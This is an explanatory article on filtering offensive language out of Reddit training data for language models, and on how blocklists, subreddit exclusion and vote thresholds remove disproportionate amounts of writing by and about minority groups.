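# Filtering offensive language out of Reddit training data, and what it removes by and about minority groups

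## How Reddit text reaches language models and why it is filtered

Reddit is a discussion website with billions of user comments on nearly every subject. Developers have used it heavily to train language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from examples. If the examples contain abuse, the model will reproduce some of it, so developers usually filter Reddit text before training on it. They delete comments that contain certain words, leave out whole communities, or use another program to score each comment for offensiveness. These filters also delete harmless writing by and about minority groups, such as a coming-out story that quotes a slur or a frank answer to a question about sexual health.

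### Reddit and its three routes into training data

Reddit is divided into subreddits, communities organized by topic, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Users post text, pictures or links to other sites. Others, nearly always under pseudonyms, comment on the post or reply to earlier comments, forming a branching discussion. Readers vote on posts and comments, whose scores are roughly upvotes minus downvotes. A post or a whole subreddit can be tagged "over 18", or NSFW ("not safe for work"), a label that covers pornography but also much serious discussion of sex and bodies. Reddit had 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*).

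Reddit comments have usually been through some filtering before a developer filters them. Moderators delete whatever breaks the rules of their subreddit, and the company can ban users or shut down whole subreddits. Many moderators also rely on Automod, a tool that can automatically remove, filter or approve posts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* that Reddit replaced parts of Automod with AI rules enforcement in August 2026.

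Reddit gets into training data in three ways: as dialogue, as documents, and as a guide to other websites.

Chatbot developers use Reddit comment chains as training dialogue. In *DIALOGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) treated each path from a post down to a final reply as one conversation. If post A draws comment B, and B draws replies C and D, the conversations are A-B-C and A-B-D. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) trained a Facebook model to produce each comment from the full thread above it. They used 1.5 billion comments up to July 2019 from Pushshift, a third-party archive of Reddit. Microsoft also used comment chains to train its later dialogue model, GODEL.

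In this format, removing one comment can also remove its replies. When a comment failed one of their checks, for example because it contained a link or its author was a known bot, Roller and colleagues removed it and every reply beneath it. Removing B would therefore also remove C and D, whatever they said. Those checks didn't test for offensiveness, but a filter for offensive words that worked the same way would also remove every reply beneath a flagged comment.

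Developers can also ignore the reply structure and add posts and comments as documents to a general pretraining corpus, alongside web pages and books. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text of all kinds. The first versions of Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, included Reddit text in this form. A comment that stands alone as a document appears without the remark it was answering, and perhaps without the name of the subreddit. A human reader would want both to tell banter from abuse.

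The remaining route need not bring in any Reddit comments. For WebText, the corpus behind its model GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted, using the votes as a ready-made judgement of quality. OpenWebText is a public re-creation of it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) recounts that OpenAI built the training set for GPT-3 with a classifier that picked out web pages resembling the ones Reddit had linked to, along with Wikipedia and a collection of books. Such a classifier is a quality filter, meaning a rule or model that keeps text resembling an approved sample or meeting formal criteria such as length. It reportedly worked well against unintelligible pages, but nobody had measured what else it removed. Selecting pages by Reddit links doesn't guarantee decent content either, since GPT-2's training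 data included 63,000 documents from banned subreddits, according to a count by Gehman and colleagues that Bender and colleagues cite.

Developers who want Reddit text in 2026 increasingly need Reddit's permission. The company has licensed its content to OpenAI and Google in deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), but it announced no new licence in its July results, and International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) relayed reports that Google's would lapse. Reddit is also ending free access to its Data API, the interface through which outside programs read the site. According to Rijo's *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (2026), it will accept no new requests for public access after October 31, 2026, start cutting off unregistered apps on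 January 12, 2027, and close the API to everyone else in March. Academic researchers have to move to Reddit's own developer platform or sign an agreement. Reddit has also sued companies that it alleges copied its text without permission. Its suit against Anthropic makes five claims under California law, including breach of contract, and in March 2026 a federal judge returned the case to a state court without ruling on the merits, according to Rijo's *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026). A suit from October 2025 accuses the data scraper SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reports that it can go ahead, and Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* adds that the Manhattan judge left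 most of it standing. Critics dislike the precedent, as the title of Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) shows. Outsiders who cannot obtain the unfiltered text because of these restrictions cannot count what a filter removed from it.

### What developers are trying to remove

Reddit contains a lot of text that a company would not want its chatbot to imitate. Roller and colleagues ran two automatic checks, a list of unsafe words and a trained classifier, on human-written Reddit replies. The list flagged 12.9% of them and the classifier 18.5%. On ConvAI2, a set of conversations in which paid crowdworkers got to know each other, the same checks flagged 0.32% and 3.8%.

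After training on Reddit alone, a small version of the chatbot picked up the habit. The classifier flagged 17.8% of its replies to Reddit threads as unsafe, almost the human rate, while the word list flagged only 4.4%, about a third of the human rate. Further training on crowdworkers' conversations lowered these figures to 9.5% and 0.6%. All these percentages include harmless replies that the tools flagged, so they are not rates of actual abuse.

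Zhang and colleagues filtered their Reddit data for offensive language, but their model still occasionally produced toxic replies, so they held back the code that generates its answers. Roller and colleagues doubt that filtering training data could ever be enough, because models tend to copy the language in their input. An abusive user can therefore draw abuse out of a model trained on clean data.

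People in this field often use four words for bad text interchangeably: "obscene", "hateful", "toxic" and "offensive". Obscene text contains sexual or scatological language, whether or not it has a target. Hateful text attacks or demeans people because they belong to a group. "Toxic", the term classifier builders prefer, usually means rude or disrespectful enough to drive others out of a conversation. "Offensive" is the loosest term, since what offends depends on the reader, and it works best as an umbrella for the other three. A nurse's explicit advice about anal sex may be obscene by the standard of a word list without being hateful, while "Those people were never fit to live among us" is hateful but contains no obscene words.

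The common filters fit these categories unevenly. A blocklist removes any text that contains a listed word or phrase, so it detects obscenity fairly well but detects hatred only when it comes with a slur. Subreddit exclusion removes everything in a listed subreddit, regardless of content. A toxicity classifier scores each text for how likely it is to be hateful, abusive or obscene, and the developer deletes texts that score above a chosen threshold. All these methods produce false positives, which are harmless texts marked as offensive. Finding out which groups these errors affect most requires measuring the removal rate, the share of a given kind of text that the filter deletes, separately for each group, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate for one group. For example, a filter that deletes 2% of all comments could delete 20% of those by transgender users.

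Two invented comments show why false positives are hard to avoid. One user writes, "Some dyke just moved in next door, there goes the street." Another writes, "Went to my first dyke march today and cried the whole way, I finally have my people." The first user attacks a woman for being a lesbian, while the second uses the same word for a group she is happy to have joined. A blocklist either deletes both comments or keeps both, depending on whether it includes the word.

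The marcher's word is a reclaimed slur, one that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a neutral or friendly sense. Popa-Wyatt, in *Reclamation*, starts from the idea that slurring someone assigns roles: the speaker takes a dominant role and pushes the target into a subordinate one. On that account, a slur offends because of what the speaker does to someone with it, and the marcher isn't doing that to anyone. If so, a filter that matches words would struggle here, because it checks only the comment, and much of the evidence about roles (who is speaking, to whom, in which subreddit) lies outside it. Developers can't fix this with a list of approved reclaimed words either, since many lesbians would rather not hear this one even from friends.

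### The argument of Bender and colleagues

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* makes the best-known objection to blocklists in about a paragraph, but the paper mostly warns against building ever larger models from text nobody has examined. Bender and colleagues argue that a huge collection of web text looks diverse but isn't, because each step in producing and collecting it narrows whose writing is included. Young people and people in rich countries are online more. In a 2016 Pew survey, 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Harassment makes the big platforms less welcoming to marginalised people, though the paper's evidence for this comes from Twitter, not Reddit. The blogs and forums some of them set up instead attract fewer links, so the crawlers that gather training data are less likely to find those sites.

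The last step is filtering. The paper's example is C4, a corpus of web pages that Google cleaned by discarding every page with a word from a list of about 400, most of them to do with sex. Bender and colleagues grant that this may remove pornography and certain kinds of hate speech. But the list also includes words like "twink", gay slang for a slim young man, so the filter removes pages from online spaces that LGBTQ people built for themselves. Bender and colleagues conclude that developers who filter out the talk of marginalised people "fail to provide training data that reclaims slurs" and that describes those people in a positive light. The corpus keeps whatever anyone wrote about them without using a listed word, including politely worded hostility.

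This argument is plausible, but little measurement supports it. Bender and colleagues read the word list but did not count the pages it removed or compare models trained with and without them. They still say the filter "undoubtedly" affects LGBTQ spaces. Their example also concerns web pages, which are longer than most Reddit comments and so more likely to contain a listed word.

The argument holds only if the word list deletes a sizeable share of the friendly writing, and if losing that writing does more damage than the deleted abuse would have done. Neither is obvious. If a slur appears in fifty attacks for every reclaimed use, deleting every instance might well leave the group better portrayed. In a subreddit that lesbians run for each other, reclaimed uses would probably outnumber attacks. The ratio will differ by word and by community, so it has to be counted.

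Bender and colleagues recommend that developers choose deliberately what goes into a corpus and collect no more than they can document, rather than gathering all they can and filtering it afterwards.

"By and about minority groups" covers two kinds of text that filters can treat quite differently. A Black teenager's comment on a basketball game, written in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, is text by a group and may not mention any group. A newspaper report on a new mosque is text about a group, whoever wrote it. A filter removes the teenager's comment if its classifier wrongly labels dialect as rude, and it removes the mosque report if the classifier reacts to identity mentions, words that name a group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "transgender". A coming-out story is both by and about its group, so a filter can remove it for either reason.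 Text by a group is much harder to study on Reddit than text about one, because users are pseudonymous. Researchers have to infer who wrote a comment from its dialect, a remark like "as a trans man", or the subreddit, and each of these guesses is sometimes wrong.

A model can then fail a group by portraying it badly or by having learned too little about it. Bad portrayal includes slurs and insults, but also subtler associations. Bender and colleagues cite work by Hutchinson and colleagues, which found that BERT, an early Google language model, linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words. The same work found that gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction were overrepresented in texts about mental illness. A model that has learned too little about a group might misread African American English, or have nothing useful to tell a lesbian teenager who asks how to come out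 to her parents.

Developers filter training data to reduce hostile portrayals of minority groups, at the risk of leaving little text about them. Filtering can also make a larger share of the remaining text hostile. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 comments about transgender people, 200 of them hostile and 800 friendly. A filter deletes 100 of the hostile comments because they contain slurs, and 500 of the friendly ones because they quote slurs or talk about bodies and sex. The number of hostile comments has halved, but their share of the comments about transgender people has risen from a fifth to a quarter.

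## Removing text that contains listed words

A blocklist filter is the easiest way to remove offensive text. A programmer can write one in a few lines of code and run it over billions of comments. The programmer only has to decide which words to list, what counts as a match, and how much text to delete for each match.

Someone in a subreddit for lesbian parents might write, "We told her mum about the baby last night and she cried. Sex ed at my school never mentioned women like us, so I learned everything here." If the list includes "sex", a program that converts the comment to lower case before searching it will find one match, in the second sentence. A filter that deletes sentences would remove only that sentence, while one that deletes comments would also remove the news about the baby. If a web crawler has saved the whole discussion as one page and the filter deletes pages, that one match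 would also remove everything other people wrote in the thread.

The matching rule can also cause errors. A program that looks for a string of letters anywhere in a text will find "ass" inside "classic". Coding Horror's *Obscenity Filters* repeats a story about a program that replaced offensive strings with politer ones and left the phrase "clbuttic mistake" in an archive of computer-club conversations. Programmers can prevent this by requiring a space or punctuation mark on either side of the word, but that doesn't work in Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words. In *UniMax*, Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) found listed terms in those languages that were also fragments of common, harmless words. They dropped from the list every term that removed more than 10% of a language's documents, and the Chinese part of their corpus more than doubled.

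English filters mostly have a different problem. The comment above does contain the listed word "sex", but it is harmless. Better matching can't fix that, so what gets removed depends heavily on who chose the words and for what purpose.

### A list made for search suggestions

The list of about 400 words that Bender and colleagues criticised is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which the stock photograph company Shutterstock used to filter its autocomplete and image recommendations. Shutterstock's engineers chose entries by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They admitted that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures, and they invited other people to add words. The list also has versions in more than two dozen languages besides English.

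This much caution makes sense for autocomplete, because users can type the rest of a word themselves if the search box doesn't finish it. Other companies were at least as cautious. *Google Instant Blacklist Attributed to Imperfect Autocomplete* (Boulton, 2010) reported that Google's search-as-you-type feature showed nothing for "lesbian" or "bisexual", which Google attributed to a system it was still refining. A company can put a word like "sex" on an autocomplete blocklist without thinking that pages containing it are bad.

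Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) at Google used Shutterstock's list to help clean the training data for their model T5. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* describes how they made this large English dataset, C4, from one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most of their cleaning rules targeted junk. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, and dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained a curly bracket, which usually meant computer code. They also removed every page, however long, that contained even one word on the list.

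Orr, in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, interviewed one of C4's creators in 2022 about this choice. Nine engineers worked on T5, and none of them was in charge of the dataset. Nobody on the team wanted to define harmful content for everyone else, and Google wouldn't have let them publish their own exclusion list. A ready-made public list solved both problems, and the creator called it "the best bad option", but it meant that nobody judged, word by word, whether a language model should read pages containing these words. The loss of text about marginalised people was "somewhat expected but not intended".

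The list spread anyway to mC4, the multilingual successor to C4, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). Orr reports that C4 made up an eighth of the training data for Google's chatbot model LaMDA. Microsoft also used blocklists for DialoGPT and GODEL, its two models trained on Reddit dialogue.

More recent projects have used the list more cautiously. When Chung and colleagues rebuilt mC4 with pages up to August 2022, they kept a random 0.1% of the matching documents so that a model would see every term at least occasionally. This might help a model recognise abuse, but nearly all the matching pages are still removed. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) used the list to count offensive terms in the training data of Apertus, an open language model, rather than to delete pages. The list is also out of date. Volunteers who compiled a successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*,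 describe the original as no longer maintained. Their version has over 50,000 words in 75 languages.

### What the list removed from C4

Google released the code for C4 but not the text, so at first outsiders couldn't easily see what the blocklist had removed. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus and made a second version without the blocklist. The pages found only in the second version were the ones the blocklist had removed.

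Filtering with the list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens (roughly, words or punctuation marks) to 156 billion. It removed under 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens.

To see what the removed documents were about, Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 and used a program to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, so pornography was clearly a minority of what the filter removed. Other clusters dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion, video games and baby care. The remaining 69% of documents were not all harmless, because some of their clusters consisted of hate speech, and a cluster about politics can contain plenty of abuse.

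They then tested whether pages that mentioned certain groups were more likely to disappear. They wrote 22 search patterns for identity mentions and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each mention and removal:

PMI(mention, removed) = log [ P(mention and removed) / ( P(mention) × P(removed) ) ]

P(mention) is the share of all pages that contain the word, P(removed) is the share that the filter deleted, and P(mention and removed) is the share that contain the word and were deleted. If the word were unrelated to removal, the top and bottom of the fraction would be equal and the PMI would be zero. The fraction equals the removal rate for pages with the word divided by the removal rate for all pages. About 7.6% of all pages were removed, so if the filter had deleted 15.2% of the pages with some word, the fraction would be 2 and the PMI, in base-2 logarithms, would be 1.

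Words for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual") had the highest scores. Words for racial and ethnic groups scored lower. The high score for "heterosexual" suggests that much of the effect comes from the topic, since people who write about orientation often write about sex, and "sex" is on the list. The scores for race are harder to interpret because the pattern for Black people matched every use of the word "black", including phrases like "black shoes".

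A high PMI could be a good result if the removed pages were pornography that used "lesbian" as a search term, and many of them probably were. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and classed 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones as non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the documents they read were therefore offensive or sexual, which people who cite this study against blocklists should mention.

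The sample is small. If it had 50 documents for each word, the percentages stand for 11 and 18 documents, and the true shares could plausibly range from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay". The percentages also measure how many of the deleted pages were harmless, not the removal rate. To find what share of harmless pages about lesbians the filter removed, someone would also have to read the pages about lesbians that it kept.

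The deletions also affected how T5 splits words. The model processes text in pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and Google built the English part of that vocabulary from the filtered corpus. The vocabulary doesn't include "sex", so T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### Removal by dialect

To study text by a group, Dodge and colleagues used dialect as a stand-in, since they considered it infeasible and ethically doubtful to guess the race of individual authors. A statistical model sorted each page into one of four varieties of English, and they compared the two versions of C4. The blocklist had removed:

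| Variety of English assigned by the model | Removal rate |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

After filtering, the model assigned 97.8% of the documents to White-aligned English, 0.09% to Hispanic-aligned English and 0.07% to AAE.

The blocklist accounts for only part of the rarity of AAE in C4. It kept 580 of every 1,000 AAE pages and 938 of every 1,000 White-aligned pages. Dividing 580 by 938 gives 0.62, so the filter cut the amount of AAE relative to White-aligned English by about 38%, however much of each there was to begin with.

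About 256,000 of C4's 365 million documents (0.07%) are in AAE. If these are the 58% that survived the blocklist, there were about 441,000 AAE documents before filtering, out of 395 million (0.11%). In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) later counted the documents in both versions directly and got similar results: 447,032 AAE documents (0.11%) without the blocklist and 280,604 (0.07%) with it. By their count, the blocklist removed 37% of the AAE documents, slightly less than the 42% Dodge and colleagues found.

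So if Google had never used the list, roughly one page in 900 would have been in AAE instead of one in 1,400. The filter clearly made AAE scarcer, but most of the scarcity has other causes. People use AAE more in speech and casual messages than on web pages of five sentences or more. C4's other rules, such as dropping lines without a final punctuation mark, may also have removed some, but nobody has calculated the dialect shares for the raw crawl. Other corpora have the same shortage. Deas and colleagues examined a dozen, and even RedPajama-v2, which had relatively little filtering, reached only 0.18% AAE.

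### How far to trust the dialect model

All these figures depend on a model that learned from tweets. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built it for *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They took tweets with a location, looked up the racial make-up of each neighbourhood in US census data, and averaged the result for each user. The model learned which words went with which kind of neighbourhood. It estimates what proportion of a message comes from each group's typical vocabulary, as *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) explains. Dodge and colleagues gave each web page the label with the highest probability.

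The model scores text by its individual words and ignores grammar, so it can classify a web page full of rappers' names as AAE. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of the dialect judge 1,054 pages that the model had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages to which the model gave a 50% to 60% probability of AAE, but in only 23% of those it scored above 90%. Many of the misclassified pages were lists of search terms and artists. Of the pages in C4 that did contain features of the dialect, the judges thought about half were probably not written by a native speaker.

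Another concern is circularity. Some words that are common in Black users' tweets, such as the reclaimed form of the n-word, are also on the blocklist. A page containing one is more likely to be labeled AAE and certain to be removed. This would raise the measured removal rate for AAE even if pages in the dialect were otherwise no more likely to contain a listed word. The filter does remove those pages, but the 42% is best read as a removal rate for pages with a certain vocabulary, many of which were not written by AAE speakers.

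Deas and colleagues also used a separate tool that detects 17 grammatical constructions of AAE, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". All 17 were less frequent in the filtered version of C4. Leaving out "is" was the most common of them before filtering and far less common afterwards. Blocklists don't include grammatical constructions, so this is better evidence that the filter removed the dialect itself, although this tool wasn't made for web text either.

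In the version without the blocklist, the same readers judged a larger share of the AAE pages inappropriate for a language model to produce, or likely to reinforce stereotypes. So the blocklist did remove some text that speakers of the dialect would not want a model to learn, but the readers still judged 28.9% of the remaining pages inappropriate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. These numbers are not very reliable, because the readers hardly agreed with each other on either question.

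Dodge and colleagues concluded that developers shouldn't use blocklists on web text at all. Their measurements are strong evidence that this list removed too much text and affected some groups more than others. Their evidence for using no list is weaker, because dropping the list would also restore pornography and abuse, and the study didn't compare models trained with and without the filter.

### Why long texts are removed more often

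The filter removed 30 million pages containing 42 billion tokens, or about 1,400 tokens per page. The pages it kept averaged 427 tokens. A rule that deletes a page for a single match would tend to remove longer pages, even if listed words were no more frequent in them than in short ones.

Suppose each word in a text has the same small probability p of being on the list, independently of the other words. The chance that one word is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that all n words are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The text is removed in every other case:

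P(hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows the result for a writer who uses a listed word once every 10,000 words and for one who uses a listed word once every 1,000.

| Length of text | One listed word in 10,000 | One listed word in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 200 words | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 500 words | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 1,400 words | 13.1% | 75.4% |

Swearing comes in bursts, and a text with ten listed words is still removed only once, so the formula overstates the number of texts removed for a given number of listed words. But the general pattern holds, and it complicates the dialect results. Under the formula, AAE pages would need to contain about 8.5 times as many listed words on average to produce a removal rate of 42% against 6.2%. Their writers may use such words more often, the pages may be longer, or both. Song lyrics and long forum threads could account for part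 of the gap, and Dodge and colleagues didn't adjust for length.

The formula is partly reassuring for Reddit. If a filter checks each comment separately, most comments are short enough that a match is unlikely, and a false positive removes 20 words instead of 1,400. C4 provides no direct test of this because it excludes pages with fewer than five sentences.

However, swearing seems to be much more common on Reddit than on web pages, so a filter may still remove many comments even though they are short. Roller and colleagues' word list flagged 12.9% of human-written Reddit replies. If those replies averaged 20 words (an assumption), the formula gives about one listed word in 145. The same calculation for C4 before the blocklist, with an average of about 500 tokens per page, gives one in 6,300. The comparison is crude because the two lists differ, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain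 a forty-fold gap.

Differences between groups also persist when comments are short, because the removal rate is then almost proportional to how often people use listed words. In the table, the writer who uses listed words ten times as often has 20-word texts removed about ten times as often, but 1,400-word texts only about six times as often. A subreddit about sexual health in which one word in 50 is on the list would lose a third of its 20-word comments, most of them presumably harmless.

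If the filter also deletes the replies to a flagged comment, length again raises the chance of removal. The tenth comment in a chain of 20-word comments is kept only if none of the 200 words up to and including it is listed. At one listed word in 1,000, its chance of removal rises from 2% to 18%. Long, detailed conversations would be affected most, including those in which someone explains how they came out and others ask questions.

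### What a list misses

A blocklist lets through openly hateful remarks that contain no listed word. Dodge and colleagues point out that it also lets through innuendo and microaggressions, which are small, often indirect slights against members of a group.

Writers can also get past a list by changing the spelling. Among the AAE pages left in C4, Deas and colleagues found "fuk" and words with some letters replaced by asterisks. Developers can add variants to the list, but people invent new ones, and each addition may also match harmless text. Some listed words remain even when spelled exactly as on the list. Orr notes that "swastika" appears more than 72,000 times in C4 although it is on the list. This may be because Google copied the list before someone added the word.

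How much hatred a word list catches depends on the target. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the live-streaming site Twitch, tested the site's filter with two research collections of hateful messages. Before running its other checks, the filter blocked messages that contained particular slurs, most often the n-word. That step accounted for 37.4% of the anti-Black hate that the system caught, but only 8.6% of the anti-Muslim hate and 6.1% of the antisemitic hate. These figures come from a chat filter, not training data, but a word list applied to training data would presumably be uneven in the same way. It can find a fair amount of the hostility towards a group if that hostility usually comes with one notorious slur, but very little if people express it in ordinary words, about immigration or banking for example.

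The choice of list also affects which text is removed. According to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), the words matched most often from Shutterstock's list concern pornography, while those from Hatebase, a database of hate-speech terms, concern racism and misogyny. A developer who uses Shutterstock's list to protect minority groups from hatred will therefore mostly filter out text containing pornographic terms.

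Developers who replace word lists with classifiers still partly depend on lists, because researchers often search for keywords to collect the examples of abuse that classifiers learn from. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, point out that classifiers trained on such data tend to be highly sensitive to slurs, so they can give a high abuse score to a comment that discusses or reclaims one.

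## Excluding whole subreddits and low-scoring posts

Reddit comments come with information that most web pages lack: the subreddit they were posted in, the score other users gave them, and whether a moderator removed them. A developer can filter on this information without looking at the words. That avoids some of the mistakes of a blocklist, but it relies on decisions that Reddit's users, moderators and managers usually made for reasons unrelated to training data.

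### Three Reddit pipelines

For DialoGPT, Zhang and colleagues started with comment chains from 2005 to 2017. They dropped a conversation if the reply contained a phrase from a large blocklist, and left out "a large number of subreddits" as likely to contain offensive content. The blocklist applied only to the reply, the part the model would learn to write. If one user wrote that a stranger had called her a dyke and another answered, "I'm so sorry, are you somewhere safe?", the exchange could stay in.

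Some of their other rules had nothing to do with offensiveness but also affected personal conversations. A message and its reply could not exceed 200 words together, which ruled out most long coming-out stories. A reply also needed at least one of the 50 most common English words, to check that it was in English, so "Congrats, sis!" would have failed. After filtering, 147,116,725 conversations remained. Zhang and colleagues did not print the blocklist or the list of subreddits, or give the length of either.

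Peng, Galley and colleagues (2022) describe Microsoft's next dialogue model in *GODEL*. They write in their ethics statement that they filtered Reddit with a list of blocked words, removed "troll" replies such as those with many downvotes, and excluded every subreddit that was marked NSFW or that Reddit had banned. Together these filters cut the data to 25% of its original size. The paper doesn't break the loss down by filter, so it is unclear how much came from excluding subreddits.

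The two descriptions probably concern the same data, because Peng and colleagues say they reused DialoGPT's 147 million conversations. If so, Microsoft filtered DialoGPT's data using rules about downvotes and NSFW subreddits that Zhang and colleagues didn't mention. And if the 25% refers to conversations, the unfiltered collection held about 590 million, of which Microsoft discarded about 440 million. Microsoft released code for extracting the data, but neither paper names any excluded subreddits.

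The Allen Institute disclosed much more about Dolma. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) documents version 1.0 of the corpus and lists no Reddit portion. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in a longer paper of the same name, describe version 1.6, which has 377 million Reddit posts and comments containing 89 billion tokens, about 3% of the corpus.

Soldaini and colleagues started with everything in the Pushshift archive up to March 2023 and excluded all text from 26,123 subreddits. From the rest, they removed anything that users had deleted or tagged "over 18", or that moderators had removed. They also dropped comments under 500 characters (roughly 90 words), opening posts under 400 characters, and comments with a score below 3. They then ran a toxicity classifier on what was left.

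Soldaini and colleagues built the subreddit list by merging several existing lists of banned subreddits and adding every subreddit in which more than 10% of posts were tagged NSFW. They published the list with their software as subreddit_blocklist.txt, so members of a community can check whether their subreddit is on it. This is an improvement on the Microsoft papers. But Soldaini and colleagues don't report how many entries came from bans and how many from the 10% rule, or how much text each rule removed. They give a percentage for nearly every web page filter, but say only that the Reddit filters "substantially reduce the original data".

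DialoGPT and Dolma therefore contain almost opposite parts of Reddit. A 400-word account of coming out to a religious family is too long for DialoGPT but long enough for Dolma. A two-sentence comment about coming out and a kind one-line reply could go into DialoGPT, but both are too short for Dolma.

### How exclusion differs from word matching

Any blocklist that included "dyke" would remove the woman's comment about her first dyke march. Subreddit exclusion would remove it only if she had posted it in a subreddit on the exclusion list, where the filter removes every comment, including harmless replies such as "thanks, that really helped".

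Exclusion can also remove hateful text that contains no slurs, which a blocklist would miss. A developer who knows that a subreddit exists to insult Black people can exclude all of it without finding the insult in each comment.

Wrongly excluding a subreddit mostly removes text written by a minority group. Gay men, for example, talk to each other mainly in a small number of subreddits. People talk about gay men all over Reddit, including in subreddits for news, politics, sport and jokes, and many of those writers are straight. If one of the small number of subreddits is excluded, what its members wrote there about themselves is removed from the corpus, while what outsiders wrote about them elsewhere remains.

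The 10% rule could easily cause such a loss. Suppose a subreddit supports transgender people who are recovering from surgery. Of its 1,000 posts, 120 have the NSFW tag because they show healing wounds or ask when it is safe to have sex again. That is 12%, so the filter excludes the whole subreddit, including the other 880 posts, which are about insurance, time off work and what to tell one's parents, and every comment beneath them. If members had tagged 90 posts, the filter would have removed only those 90.

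Dolma already discards tagged posts individually in every subreddit, so putting this subreddit on the list additionally removes only its comments and untagged posts.

A rule of this kind is still useful because users in a pornographic subreddit don't tag every post, and the comments under a tagged picture may have no tag of their own. If 95% of a subreddit's posts are tagged, the other 5% are probably pornographic too, and a post-by-post filter would let them through. If only 12% are tagged, that is weak evidence about the rest. A limit of 50% would presumably still catch most pornographic subreddits while sparing many support groups, but Soldaini and colleagues don't explain why they chose 10%.

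The rule also depends on how carefully people use the tag. Moderators who ask members to tag anything about bodies, so that nobody opens a surgical photograph at work, bring their subreddit closer to the limit, while a subreddit with the same content but careless moderators stays below it. A subreddit full of politely worded hostility to immigrants also stays below the limit, because the tag is mainly for sex and gore. The developer can't exclude that subreddit until Reddit bans it.

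### How Reddit's bans feed the lists

On June 29, 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits under a new policy against communities that promote hatred based on identity or vulnerability. Vanian (2020), in *Reddit bans r/The_Donald as it updates its policies about hate speech*, reported that the banned subreddits included r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/ChapoTrapHouse, which was associated with a political podcast. Reddit said that the vast majority were inactive and that only about 200 had more than ten daily users.

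Even if Dolma's list of 26,123 subreddits includes every subreddit from that day, they make up less than 8% of the list, and the active ones less than 1%. The number of subreddits on a list is a poor measure of how much text it removes, because one large community can hold more text than thousands of inactive ones.

Bans also produce near-empty entries. In 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, where about 150,000 subscribers mocked photographs of fat people. Saleem (2021) found in *Abusive Language Through the Lens of Online Communities* that its users created almost 100 replacements in response, which Reddit's administrators then had to deal with.

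A list of bans also includes only the subreddits Reddit had banned by a certain date. In 2014 the moderators of r/blackladies, a subreddit for Black women, published an open letter about the racist posts it kept receiving. According to Vanian, one of them said in 2020 that a promise by Reddit's co-founder to address their complaints had produced no results. Filtering Reddit by bans alone in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues published DialoGPT, would have kept all of r/The_Donald.

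A ban also doesn't remove the people who wrote the abuse. Saleem compared the most active users of r/fatpeoplehate with random Reddit users before and after the ban. Many of the r/fatpeoplehate users stopped commenting altogether, and the group as a whole became less active. But right after the ban, users of the subreddit flooded related communities, whose members and moderators had to downvote or delete their comments. A filter that excludes r/fatpeoplehate doesn't remove what these users posted elsewhere.

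### Votes, length and moderators

Such downvotes and deletions are also useful to a developer because they show what a community rejected. Soldaini and colleagues justify removing low-scoring comments by saying that such comments are more likely to sit deep in a thread and more likely to start angry exchanges. They also cite OpenAI's earlier use of Reddit votes to choose pages for WebText as a precedent.

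GODEL removed replies that many people had downvoted, so comments that nobody voted on passed this filter. Dolma kept only comments with a score of at least 3. Reddit gives each new comment one point automatically, so a comment needed at least two more upvotes than downvotes from other people to be kept. This removed comments that nobody had voted on as well as unpopular ones.

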